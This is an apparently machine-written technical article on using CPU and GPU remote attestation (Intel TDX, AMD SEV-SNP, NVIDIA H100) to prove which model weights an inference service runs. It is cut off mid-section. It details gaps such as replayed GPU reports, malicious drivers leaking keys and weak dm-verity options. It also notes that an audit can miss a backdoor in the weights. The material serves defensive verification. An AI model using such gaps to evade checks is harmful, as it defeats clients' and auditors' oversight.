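# Hardware Remote Attestation of the Model Weights Behind Running AI Inference

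## What is remote attestation, and what would it prove about an AI model?

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. The signing key is stored in the computer's hardware, where the machine's owners and administrators cannot access it. Network operators can use remote attestation to keep compromised devices off their networks, and some login systems use it to check that a security key is genuine. Cloud companies also offer it for AI inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A model's weights are billions of numbers stored in a set of files, and remote attestation could in principle show a customer which files produced an answer.

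Suppose an auditor has tested a set of weights and published the findings with a short fingerprint of the files, h. A client buys access to the tested model from an operator, the party that runs the inference service. The client sends prompts over the internet and receives text. It wants to know whether that text comes from the weights with fingerprint h, but it cannot visit the data centre or look at the files.

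### Why the operator's word is not enough

Operators have a motive to swap models, because a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and 45.83% failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These results don't carry over to the large official providers, and this kind of fingerprint match supports a conclusion about which model is running but doesn't prove it.

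Text alone gives the client limited evidence about which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of full-precision models from that of their quantized copies, but accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of replies against a reference model stopped working when only a fifth of them came from the substitute. Exact comparison also failed, because even with random sampling turned off, the output of commercial services never fully matched the researchers' own runs of the same models over 100 queries. *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer text-only method, works better. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 0.69 probability of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of requests, and its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.069 on 26 honest endpoints. But it tests a provider's replies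 in bulk and can't show whether any single reply came from the substitute.

The operator could promise in writing that it serves h, or attach a cryptographic signature to every reply. But if the operator holds the signing key, the signature only shows that the operator made the statement, which could be false. (The signature might still help the client in a lawsuit if the truth came out some other way.) The client needs a signature from something that has examined the software and that the operator cannot force to sign a false statement.

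### The tools, in order

A cryptographic hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. Applying H to the weight files W gives the weight digest h = H(W), which is the auditor's fingerprint. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the files and therefore the digest, so hashing distinguishes the quantized copies from the original, which the text classifiers could not do. The digest alone proves little about a running service, because an operator can repeat this short public string without having W.

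To sign a message m digitally, the holder of a private key sk computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with the matching public key pk can check that σ is a valid signature for m. In remote attestation, the private key is an attestation key stored inside the processor. It signs only measurements, which are hashes of code, configuration or data that the system has recorded.

The client needs evidence that pk belongs to a real processor and not to a key pair that the operator generated on a laptop. A certificate, which is a signed statement that ties a public key to a device, provides this evidence. The chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the next key, and so on down to the key in the individual chip. The client stores only the root public key in advance and follows this certificate chain up to it. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI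 Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chain on its Blackwell GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI inference) depends on a private key that the factory fuses into the silicon and that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system.

Signed evidence can also be old. An operator could run the right model on Monday, save the evidence, swap the model on Tuesday and send Monday's file. To prevent this replay, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the evidence after the nonce was created, but the machine may have taken the measurements much earlier, for instance at boot. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make this point in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general model of attestation that the Internet Engineering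 Task Force (IETF) published in 2023.

Those boot-time measurements come from measured boot. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel before starting that, and the kernel can do the same for an application. A common way to keep the record is a register r that software can extend but not overwrite:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(next component))

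where ‖ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious kernel can do what it likes once it runs, except remove the trace of its own loading.

Attestation would be of little use if an administrator could boot the approved software and then edit its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the administrator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system kernel outside the TEE cannot read its memory, debugging features are off, and the TEE can produce a signed document about the code inside. Inference services mostly use a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE, built on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a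 separate temporary key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, and the design treats the hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines) as a possible attacker. GPU confidential mode extends the protected area to an NVIDIA GPU, and a remote party then checks evidence from the CPU and the GPU together.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the attested claim to be true. For the client, this includes the processors and their firmware, the chip maker's handling of its keys, the operating system inside the CVM and the program that loads the weights. Cai and colleagues describe this as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. Physical access is a further concern when the operator owns the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TEEs are designed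 to stop attackers who work through software, so anyone relying on one must separately judge where the machine is and who can touch it.

### Who plays which part

The IETF's architecture assigns roles, and the audited model fits into them as follows.

| Role | Task | In the client's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The operator's server, with its CPUs and GPUs |
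| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values under a policy | A program on the client's computer, or a service that the client trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The client, who decides whether to send prompts and rely on the replies |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The auditor for h, and software publishers for the rest |

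One party may hold several roles. A client that runs its own verifier is both verifier and relying party, which is probably the safest arrangement. If the operator supplies the reference values or runs the verifier, the client has to take the operator's word. A regulator can also take the client's place. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the AI developer is the attester and the regulator is the verifier.

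Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the background-check model, the client receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to multiple clients. The passport model saves work when there are many clients, but each client has to consider how old the result is.

### One exchange, step by step

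Leaving out the differences between chip makers, an exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier picks a random nonce n and sends it to the server.
2. The server's hardware joins n to its recorded measurements m and computes σ = Sign(sk, n ‖ m) with the attestation key.
3. The server returns n, m and σ, along with the certificates for the key.
4. The verifier checks σ with the device's public key, follows the certificates to the chip maker's root and looks up whether the maker has revoked any of them.
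5. The verifier confirms that n is the number it sent, and compares m with the reference values.
6. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do.

Without the signature check, anyone on the network path could edit m. If the verifier ignores the certificates, the operator can sign with a key it generated itself. If the verifier ignores the nonce, the operator can replay old evidence. Without reference values, the verifier learns only that a genuine chip is running something.

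Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a current version of the exchange, published as a specification by the confidential computing company OPAQUE. A model's builder keeps the weights encrypted until the receiving machine passes attestation. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running workload and to an encryption key for the reply. The broker sends the decryption key for the weights only after checking certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness. OPAQUE reports running this on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. The downloadable demonstration is much weaker, because it uses synthetic evidence in an ordinary Python process and its test suite skips the GPU's cryptography. Even if the broker makes every check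 correctly, an attacker who has extracted a chip's key can produce signatures that the broker cannot distinguish from the chip's own.

When all the checks pass, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the relying party has evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. This covers less than the client asked about, since the client receives its replies after startup. The inference program also often loads the weights from files after startup, so the measurements m provide no evidence about h unless someone has arranged for them to include that digest.

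### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Companies sell several different guarantees under the name of confidential AI, and a client can receive one of them while believing it has another.

- The prompt stays private: the operator's staff and other software on the machine cannot read what the client sends or receives.
- The weights stay secret: the party that owns or rents the hardware cannot copy the model.
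- The code is unmodified: the inference software is the version whose measurement somebody published.
- The model is h: the weights that produce the replies are the ones that the auditor tested.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the privacy of user data and the secrecy of the model as independent aims, and a system may pursue either or both. They list the user's ability to verify the workload as beneficial but optional. Without it, the prompts may still be private, but the user has to trust the model owner's claim that they are. OPAQUE's specification protects the model builder's weights from the customer, which is nearly the opposite of what the client here needs.

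Some of these claims can be true when others are false. An operator could run a published inference program, unaltered, inside a CVM with encrypted connections, but load a model of 8 billion parameters when the client paid for 70 billion. The prompts would be private, but the model would be wrong. Even if the audited weights are free to download and need no secrecy, the client still wants to know that it is getting them. An operator could also serve h faithfully from an ordinary server and log every prompt.

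The claim about the model depends on the claim about the code. Ordinary software computes the digest and loads the weights, so a modified program could hash one set of files and run another. To establish h, a client therefore also has to check the measured code, and someone has to have read that code and confirmed that it uses the files it hashes.

Attestation identifies the software that is running, but it does not show that the model is safe or accurate. The IETF's text speaks of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and leaves the definition to whoever writes the verifier's policy. If the auditor overlooked a backdoor in the weights, even a client with perfect evidence for h will be using a backdoored model. Bugs in the attested program also remain, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application vulnerabilities from what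 its design protects against. Adversarial tests of a deployed model cover known kinds of threat but, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes, cannot verify that the served model is the expected one. The digest lets the auditor's findings apply to the service that the client is using. Some researchers also attest the test itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that use TEEs to produce verifiable records of a model's performance, fairness or safety scores. Such a record shows that a given test gave a given score, but the test may still be a poor one.

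### From CPU enclaves to the H100

Attested computing of this kind began on CPUs. Intel's SGX let a program set up an enclave, a protected region of memory, and obtain a quote, which is a measurement of the enclave's initial state signed with the processor's attestation key. But AI runs mostly on GPUs, which had no such protection. In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed a trusted execution environment for GPUs that changed the unit that receives commands from the host but not the computing cores. No such chip existed, so they emulated the new features on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and measured overheads of 17–33%, mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU. HIX, a 2019 proposal, instead changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, and later projects such as SAGE tried to provide protection using only software. As Gu and colleagues observe, outside researchers could not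 alter commercial GPUs. NVIDIA built confidential computing into its 2022 Hopper architecture, whose first GPU was the H100. It opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and announced in April 2024 that it was generally available for single GPUs with CUDA 12.4. The H100 needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to provide this protection.

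## What does an H100's attestation report contain?

An H100's attestation report contains signed hashes of NVIDIA's firmware and the GPU's configuration. It contains no hash of the model weights, and nothing in it identifies the program or virtual machine using the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what NVIDIA's verification tools can conclude from a report, including the driver and firmware versions, certificate status, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. Version 3.0 of the list has 31 entries for each GPU, and none of them concerns weights, a process or a confidential virtual machine.

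The report doesn't cover the weights because the GPU measures its firmware and settings at startup, before any model is loaded. NVIDIA publishes few details of this process. Most of what outsiders know comes from Gu and colleagues, who ran an H100 in a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors and modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record its exchanges with the GPU. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they inferred part of what happens there from patents, certificates and the driver's messages.

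### From power-on to the ready state

An administrator turns on GPU confidential mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The GPU's security processors, which are small controllers separate from the cores that do the arithmetic, then start one after another. The first is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Code in its read-only memory checks its firmware, and on some boards an external Microchip controller checks it too. The FSP then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which sets up the GPU and manages its resources. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite, the GSP then starts SEC2, a security processor that NVIDIA designed for confidential mode. The firmware on all three processors needs a valid signature from NVIDIA.

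NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the Linux driver, which runs inside the CVM, rather than storing it on the GPU. The driver copies two firmware images into unprotected memory and sends the FSP the address of the first, along with its hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that image and checks the signature before letting it run. The first image then loads the second and checks it the same way. Someone who controls the host could alter either image in unprotected memory, but the signature check would then fail.

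Secure boot leaves some gaps. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that correctly signed firmware may still have vulnerabilities, or NVIDIA may have revoked it, and that anyone with access to the host can change the confidential-mode settings. A verifier therefore needs to see which firmware versions and settings the GPU is using.

During start-up, the driver and the GSP also carry out a handshake under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted connections to them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the handshake includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The driver and GPU then derive all their session keys from this secret.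 Gu and colleagues counted 44 on the H100:

- 6 keys protect commands, memory transfers and fault messages between the CPU and the GSP.
- 6 keys protect the channels to SEC2.
- 32 keys belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has one key per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the kernel, which gives 8 × 2 × 2.

The weights later reach the GPU through the copy engines. Software in the CVM encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can read. A copy engine then fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe this path for weights as reasoned speculation, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is closed. (They also found that some command metadata crosses the link in plaintext.)

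Confidential mode also turns on a firewall between the host and the GPU. Normally, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU hides most registers from the host and blocks access to a protected region of its memory, which can take up about 90% of the total. Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the entire 16 MB register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 0.02% did, and 99.78% returned zero. The host could still read 1,042 fields, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what these fields do and why the host needs them.

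The GPU is now running, but it won't accept CUDA programs until software in the CVM switches it to the ready state. That software first requests the attestation report and checks it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. But the CVM sends the command to switch, so a CVM with altered software could presumably send it without checking the report. A remote client can't tell from the GPU's report whether the CVM checked it.

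### Hopper firewalls its GPU memory but doesn't encrypt it

Unlike a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP, a Hopper GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory. Once a copy engine has decrypted the weights, they sit in plaintext in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Gu and colleagues report that only access controls such as the firewall protect them. NVIDIA reasons that because HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which could easily destroy the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't intend confidential mode to stop such attacks. The GPU has to erase this memory when it passes from one virtual machine to another, since the data would otherwise be readable.

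Sources differ on what Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page, states that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", including model weights, and names Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported platforms. On Hopper, this can't mean that the GPU encrypts its HBM. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur says that Blackwell adds encryption of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and optional hardware encryption of PCIe, which would remove the need for staging buffers. It doesn't mention encryption of HBM. The PCIe feature was slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues found from NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers.

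Memory designs also differ within Blackwell. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, where they are easier to reach than HBM inside the package. Anyone who needs encrypted GPU memory should look for an explicit statement in NVIDIA's technical documents for the exact card and driver.

### What the GPU signs

NVIDIA calls the private key fused into each GPU the Device Identity Key. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at start-up from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, so different firmware should lead to a different key. NVIDIA's verification tools also check that the firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate matches the one in the report. It isn't clear which processor signs the reports, since NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it but an NVIDIA talk described the FSP. Gu and colleagues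 consider the difference unimportant for security because a client has to trust both processors.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

1. NVIDIA's root certificate, which is self-signed
2. A certificate for the GPU model
3. A certificate for the provisioner, the NVIDIA authority that certifies individual GPUs
4. The device identity certificate, for the key fused into this GPU
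5. The attestation certificate, which the GPU signs with its identity key

The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy. It then uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

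The report has 64 measurement records, each with a format field, a size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests, which are NVIDIA's signed lists of permitted values for the driver and the VBIOS. After checking the manifests' certificates and signatures, the verifier compares the records with the permitted values. If any record doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

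A mismatch can result from a legitimate repair as well as from tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by programming fuses that permanently turn off the bad channels. According to an NVIDIA advisory, this changes the GPU's measurements, and attestation can fail with drivers older than r550.127.05 because they don't recognise the change as legitimate. The measurements therefore cover some of the physical configuration as well as firmware. The manifests give the records generic numbered names, so outsiders can't easily tell what else is measured, though a verifier can still confirm that a record has an approved value.

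The word "driver" is also misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reports that the comparison with the driver manifest still passed after they loaded a modified version of the NVIDIA kernel driver. A reply explains that the manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

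The kernel driver negotiates the session keys, so a malicious driver could leak them to the host, which could then decrypt the traffic in the staging buffers. The GPU's report would look the same whether or not the driver was malicious, so the client needs evidence from the CPU to verify which driver is running.

### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers two ways to check a GPU report. The CVM can run an open-source verifier itself, or it can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the comparison and returns a signed token with the results.

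A local result is only as reliable as the software in the CVM that produces it. NVIDIA signs the tokens that NRAS issues, and the client can check the signature directly. This requires little additional trust in NVIDIA, since the client already depends on it for the chip, the firmware and the reference values. The client could also ask for the raw report and run the verifier on its own computer.

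Local checking still depends on NVIDIA's services. Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026) describes how the company's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, handles a CVM with an NVIDIA GPU. By default, the service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS and puts both results into one token. If NRAS is unavailable, the client gets no token. Intel also supports a local GPU verifier, which avoids the call to NRAS during attestation but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

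### What the CPU adds

The CPU's evidence describes the CVM. Its central field is the launch measurement, a hash of what the CPU placed in the CVM's memory before the CVM started. The hash often covers only the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the operating system.

The kernel and the software loaded after it must be tied to the launch measurement separately. On AMD systems, the virtual firmware can contain hashes of the kernel, its initial file system and its command line, so that the launch measurement covers all three. The command line can include a hash of the whole system disk, which the kernel can use to check each block it reads. If the disk contains NVIDIA's driver and the inference program, the launch measurement then covers them too.

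Intel TDX adds four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They work like the extend-only register described earlier, and software can add to them after launch. By convention, the virtual firmware and bootloader use the first three for firmware settings, the kernel and the kernel's start-up data, and leave RTMR3 to applications. AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, so systems that need them usually run a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of a security chip. The client must then also check that software's measurement.

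Both CPUs also provide a 64-byte report data field, which is large enough for a hash. Software inside the CVM chooses the contents, and the hardware signs them without interpreting them. The CPU's signature therefore shows only that software in this CVM supplied the value, and whether the value is true depends on that software.

| | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
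| Measurements added after launch | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None |
| Value chosen inside the CVM | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Values set from outside at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA |
| The CPU's own security software | MRSEAM and version numbers | Version numbers |
| Whether debugging is allowed | Attributes field | Policy field |
| What signs it | An Intel enclave on the same machine | AMD's security processor on the chip |

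Intel publishes a sample token that contains both CPU and GPU evidence. The GPU section includes the hardware model, the driver version and a successful comparison of measurements. The CPU section includes the launch measurement, the four registers and the report data. RTMR3 is all zeros because no application has added anything to it. The GPUs in the sample pass overall, but the CPU section has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. Whoever writes the verifier's policy has to decide whether to accept a machine like this.

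### The CVM as the trust anchor

Neither piece of evidence is sufficient alone. According to Intel's guide, a GPU by itself is not a complete TEE, because the CPU's TEE has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data that flows to it.

| What the client wants to check | Evidence that covers it |
| --- | --- |
| The GPU is genuine | GPU report, with NVIDIA's certificates |
| GPU firmware and settings | GPU report |
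| The CPU is genuine and its security software is current | TDX quote or SEV-SNP report |
| The CVM's virtual firmware | Launch measurement |
| The kernel, NVIDIA's kernel driver and the inference program | CPU evidence, if the launch measurement or runtime registers extend that far |
| Which GPU the CVM is using | Software in the CVM that checked the GPU |
| The model weights | Nothing, unless software in the CVM measures them |

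The CVM is the trust anchor because it holds the data before the GPU receives it, its driver sets up the encrypted connection, and its software checks whether the GPU is acceptable. Gu and colleagues note that any compromise of the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. A client would normally start with the CPU's evidence. If the launch measurement matches a CVM image whose code checks the GPU and stops if the check fails, the client has good reason to believe that a genuine GPU is attached.

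Starting with the GPU's report doesn't work as well, because the report doesn't identify the CVM that requested it. The report contains a 32-byte nonce, but the requester chooses it, and any computer with access to a genuine H100 in confidential mode can pass the nonce on and get back a valid report. An operator could therefore present a report from a GPU in another machine, so a matching nonce doesn't show that the GPU is attached to the CVM the client is talking to. The driver inside the CVM can request the report over its own SPDM session with the attached GPU, but the client can rely on that connection only after checking the driver through the CPU's measurements.

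## How does a hash of the weights get into the evidence?

The hardware takes its measurements before any model is on the machine, so the weight digest has to reach the evidence another way, usually by one of four routes. The kernel can refuse to read any weights except those whose hash is in the boot configuration. The inference server can hash the weights as it loads them and report the digest. The model's owner can encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested machine. The server can also sign every reply together with the digest. Services often combine these routes because each proves something different.

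### A hash in the boot configuration

The launch measurement can include the weights' expected hash and the code that checks it. Modelwrap, an open-source tool from the inference company Tinfoil (2026), works this way:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, at a fixed version. It checks the files against the site's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory layout.
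2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image.
3. It computes a tree of hashes over the image. The top of the tree is a 32-byte root hash, R.
4. The operator puts R on the kernel's command line, which the CPU's evidence covers.
5. The inference server reads the weights from the image as it would from any disk. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against R, and the read fails if the block doesn't match.

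Android phones have used dm-verity in a similar way since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. The kernel does the checking, so the inference server doesn't need to be modified.

A plain SHA-256 hash of the whole image wouldn't work in step 5, since the kernel would have to read the entire image before it could approve any of it. A hash tree lets the kernel check one small block at a time. Modelwrap divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into one 4,096-byte hash block. Modelwrap then hashes the hash blocks, packs those hashes into further hash blocks, and repeats this until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is R. (The tree also uses a salt, a fixed value that goes into every hash.)

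A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Ignoring the small overhead of the file system, its tree looks like this:

| Level | Number of blocks | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096, rounded up |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128, rounded up |
| Second level | 2,087 | 267,029 ÷ 128, rounded up |
| Third level | 17 | 2,087 ÷ 128, rounded up |
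| Top block | 1 | 17 hashes fit into one block |

The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB. That is 0.8% of the size of the weights, which matches the storage overhead that Tinfoil measured.

To check a block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with its entry in the first-level hash block. It then hashes that hash block and compares the result with its entry one level up, and continues until it reaches R. This takes five hashes for the first block. Later blocks usually need fewer, because 128 neighbouring blocks share a first-level hash block and the kernel can keep verified hash blocks in memory. If an operator changes a single weight, the block's hash no longer matches. The operator can recompute the tree, but this produces a different R, and the CPU's evidence would show a different command line.

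The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page lists several options that weaken the check. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still passes it to the program. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each block only the first time it reads it, so it misses changes made to the disk while the system is running. In a CVM, the host controls the disk and could make such changes. A verifier should therefore compare the whole command line with the expected one, not just look for R.

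Checking slows down loading but not inference. In Tinfoil's tests on fast solid-state drives, loading a model that wasn't already in memory took about 80% longer with dm-verity. Tinfoil expects an optimisation in Linux 6.19 to make such reads roughly 35% faster. Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2, but Tinfoil only has to do this once per model. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity can't detect changes to them.

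When the CPU's evidence contains R, the client learns that this machine can't read anything from the weight volume except the image with root hash R. This is true even before the server has read any blocks. The evidence of R doesn't show that the server uses the volume, since a program could download another model over the network instead. The client therefore also has to check the measurement of the server and of the settings that specify where it loads the weights from.

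R also differs from the auditor's digest h, even when both are computed from the same weights, because R depends on the disk image format, the block size and the salt as well as the files. For public weights, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and compare the result with the R in the evidence. An auditor could publish R alongside h, which would save each client from downloading 140 GB.

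Tinfoil considered putting the weights in the same disk image as the operating system, but that would have required a separate image for each model. It also considered signing the weight files and checking the signatures after download, but a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the check. dm-verity avoids this problem by checking the data as the server reads it.

An operator could also leave the boot image alone and supply the expected hash separately. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers inside CVMs, handles container policies. When the host launches the CVM, it puts the policy's hash into HOST_DATA on AMD or MRCONFIGID on Intel. Software inside the CVM checks that the policy it receives has this hash and then enforces it. The same fields could hold the hash of a configuration file containing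 R. The host chooses the field's value but can't change it after launch, and the client can see the value in the signed evidence.

### A digest that the server computes

The inference server can also hash the weights itself. It reads them into the CVM's protected memory, computes the digest, copies the weights to the GPU and puts the digest where the CPU will sign it. The boot image then doesn't need to contain the expected hash, so an operator can use the same image for many models. There are three places for the digest:

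- **A runtime measurement register.** The server extends one of Intel's registers, usually RTMR3, with the digest. To recompute the register's final value, the verifier also needs a list of everything that software has added to it.
- **A measurement log.** Linux has a subsystem called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which records the path and hash of files that programs open. As Imamura explains, IMA also adds each entry to a protected register, and the verifier uses the register to check that nobody has edited the log. A model split across 30 files would have 30 entries.
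- **The report data field.** The server puts the digest directly into the 64 bytes that it can choose. These bytes often also have to cover a nonce and a public key, so the server can hash all three values together and send them to the verifier separately.

The server must load the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can supply the audited weights for hashing and different weights for loading. A safer server copies each part of the file into protected memory once, hashes that copy and sends the same copy to the GPU. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that follows this rule for users' inputs by hashing the copy in protected memory. If the data is too large to keep there, the system checks it against the recorded digest on each access.

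Hashing the weights takes time at startup. On a server with an Intel TDX CVM and an H100, Duddu and He's system took 58.4 seconds to hash an 8-billion-parameter model and 65.1 seconds to hash a 9-billion-parameter one. At the 8-billion-parameter model's rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about eight and a half minutes. The system computes a single SHA-256 hash over all the weights, and SHA-256 has to process data in order. A hash tree could split the work between processor cores.

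The CPU signs the digest without checking it, so the client can rely on the digest only if the measurement belongs to a server known to hash the weights correctly. The measurement may also omit software that the client needs to identify. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines and groups them into pods. Confidential AI runs several pods in each CVM. The launch measurement covers the CVM's operating system but not the containers that start later, so two pods running different software have the same launch evidence. Phala's *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes an Intel TDX platform that addresses this by freezing the platform's measurements in RTMR3 and giving each pod a separate identity, which includes a hash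 of the pod's specification.

*PAL*M* (2026) applies the same idea to more than the weights. A client asks for an operation, such as evaluating, fine-tuning or running a model, and sends a fresh challenge. Software in the CVM measures the operation and its inputs and puts the measurements into an Intel TDX report, which is accompanied by attestation from an H100 GPU.

### A key that only an attested machine can get

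A model's owner can encrypt the weights and control who gets the key. Confidential AI's design, much like OPAQUE's specification, has a key broker that checks the server's evidence against the owner's policy before sending the key. The broker and the server run in separate CVMs, and the server decrypts the weights inside its own. A server with different software or launch settings doesn't get the key. NVIDIA's reference architecture uses a key broker in the same way and downloads encrypted models directly into the CVM's protected memory.

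Key release on its own shows that an approved machine was able to open the weights, but not that the machine used them to answer a client. The server could decrypt the audited model, leave it in memory and answer with a smaller one. The operator could also send some requests to an ordinary machine that never contacted the broker. The broker receives the evidence once, when the server requests the key, and receives none of the prompts or replies that follow.

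The client also may not learn anything from the key release, because the broker checks the evidence for the owner and the client receives neither the evidence nor the result unless someone passes it on. If the operator owns the model, it can encrypt any weights it likes with the same key. Encryption alone also doesn't guarantee that the weights are unchanged. Tinfoil encrypts private weights with dm-crypt, another part of the Linux kernel, and checks them separately with dm-verity.

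Key release is more informative when the client can also check the server. In Confidential AI's example, the approved launch settings include the location of the decrypted weights. If the client has its own evidence that this exact software is running with these settings, it has good reason to believe the server uses the decrypted weights. But that conclusion comes from the evidence about the software, so the client could draw it even if the weights had never been encrypted.

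### A signature on each reply

The evidence so far describes a machine, but the client wants to know about a particular reply. The server can link the two by signing each reply together with its input and the weight digest. The server has to create the signing key inside the CVM and keep it there so that the operator can't obtain it, and the CPU's evidence has to include the matching public key.

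Duddu and He designed the Trusted Model Environment for people who want a model to work on their private data without showing the data to each other. For example, a doctor could ask a question about another doctor's patient notes. The system signs three statements about each answer, and each signature includes a nonce from the verifier:

σ_M = Sign(sk, H(weights), nonce)

σ_in = Sign(sk, H(input), nonce)

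σ_inf = Sign(sk, H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here sk is the signing key and π is the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator gives the model. The last statement includes the other two, so changing the model or the input would invalidate it. The system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that digest for every answer. A client can hash its own input and the output it received, but it may not have the system prompt. Duddu and He assume that the prompt's owner publishes a hash for comparison.

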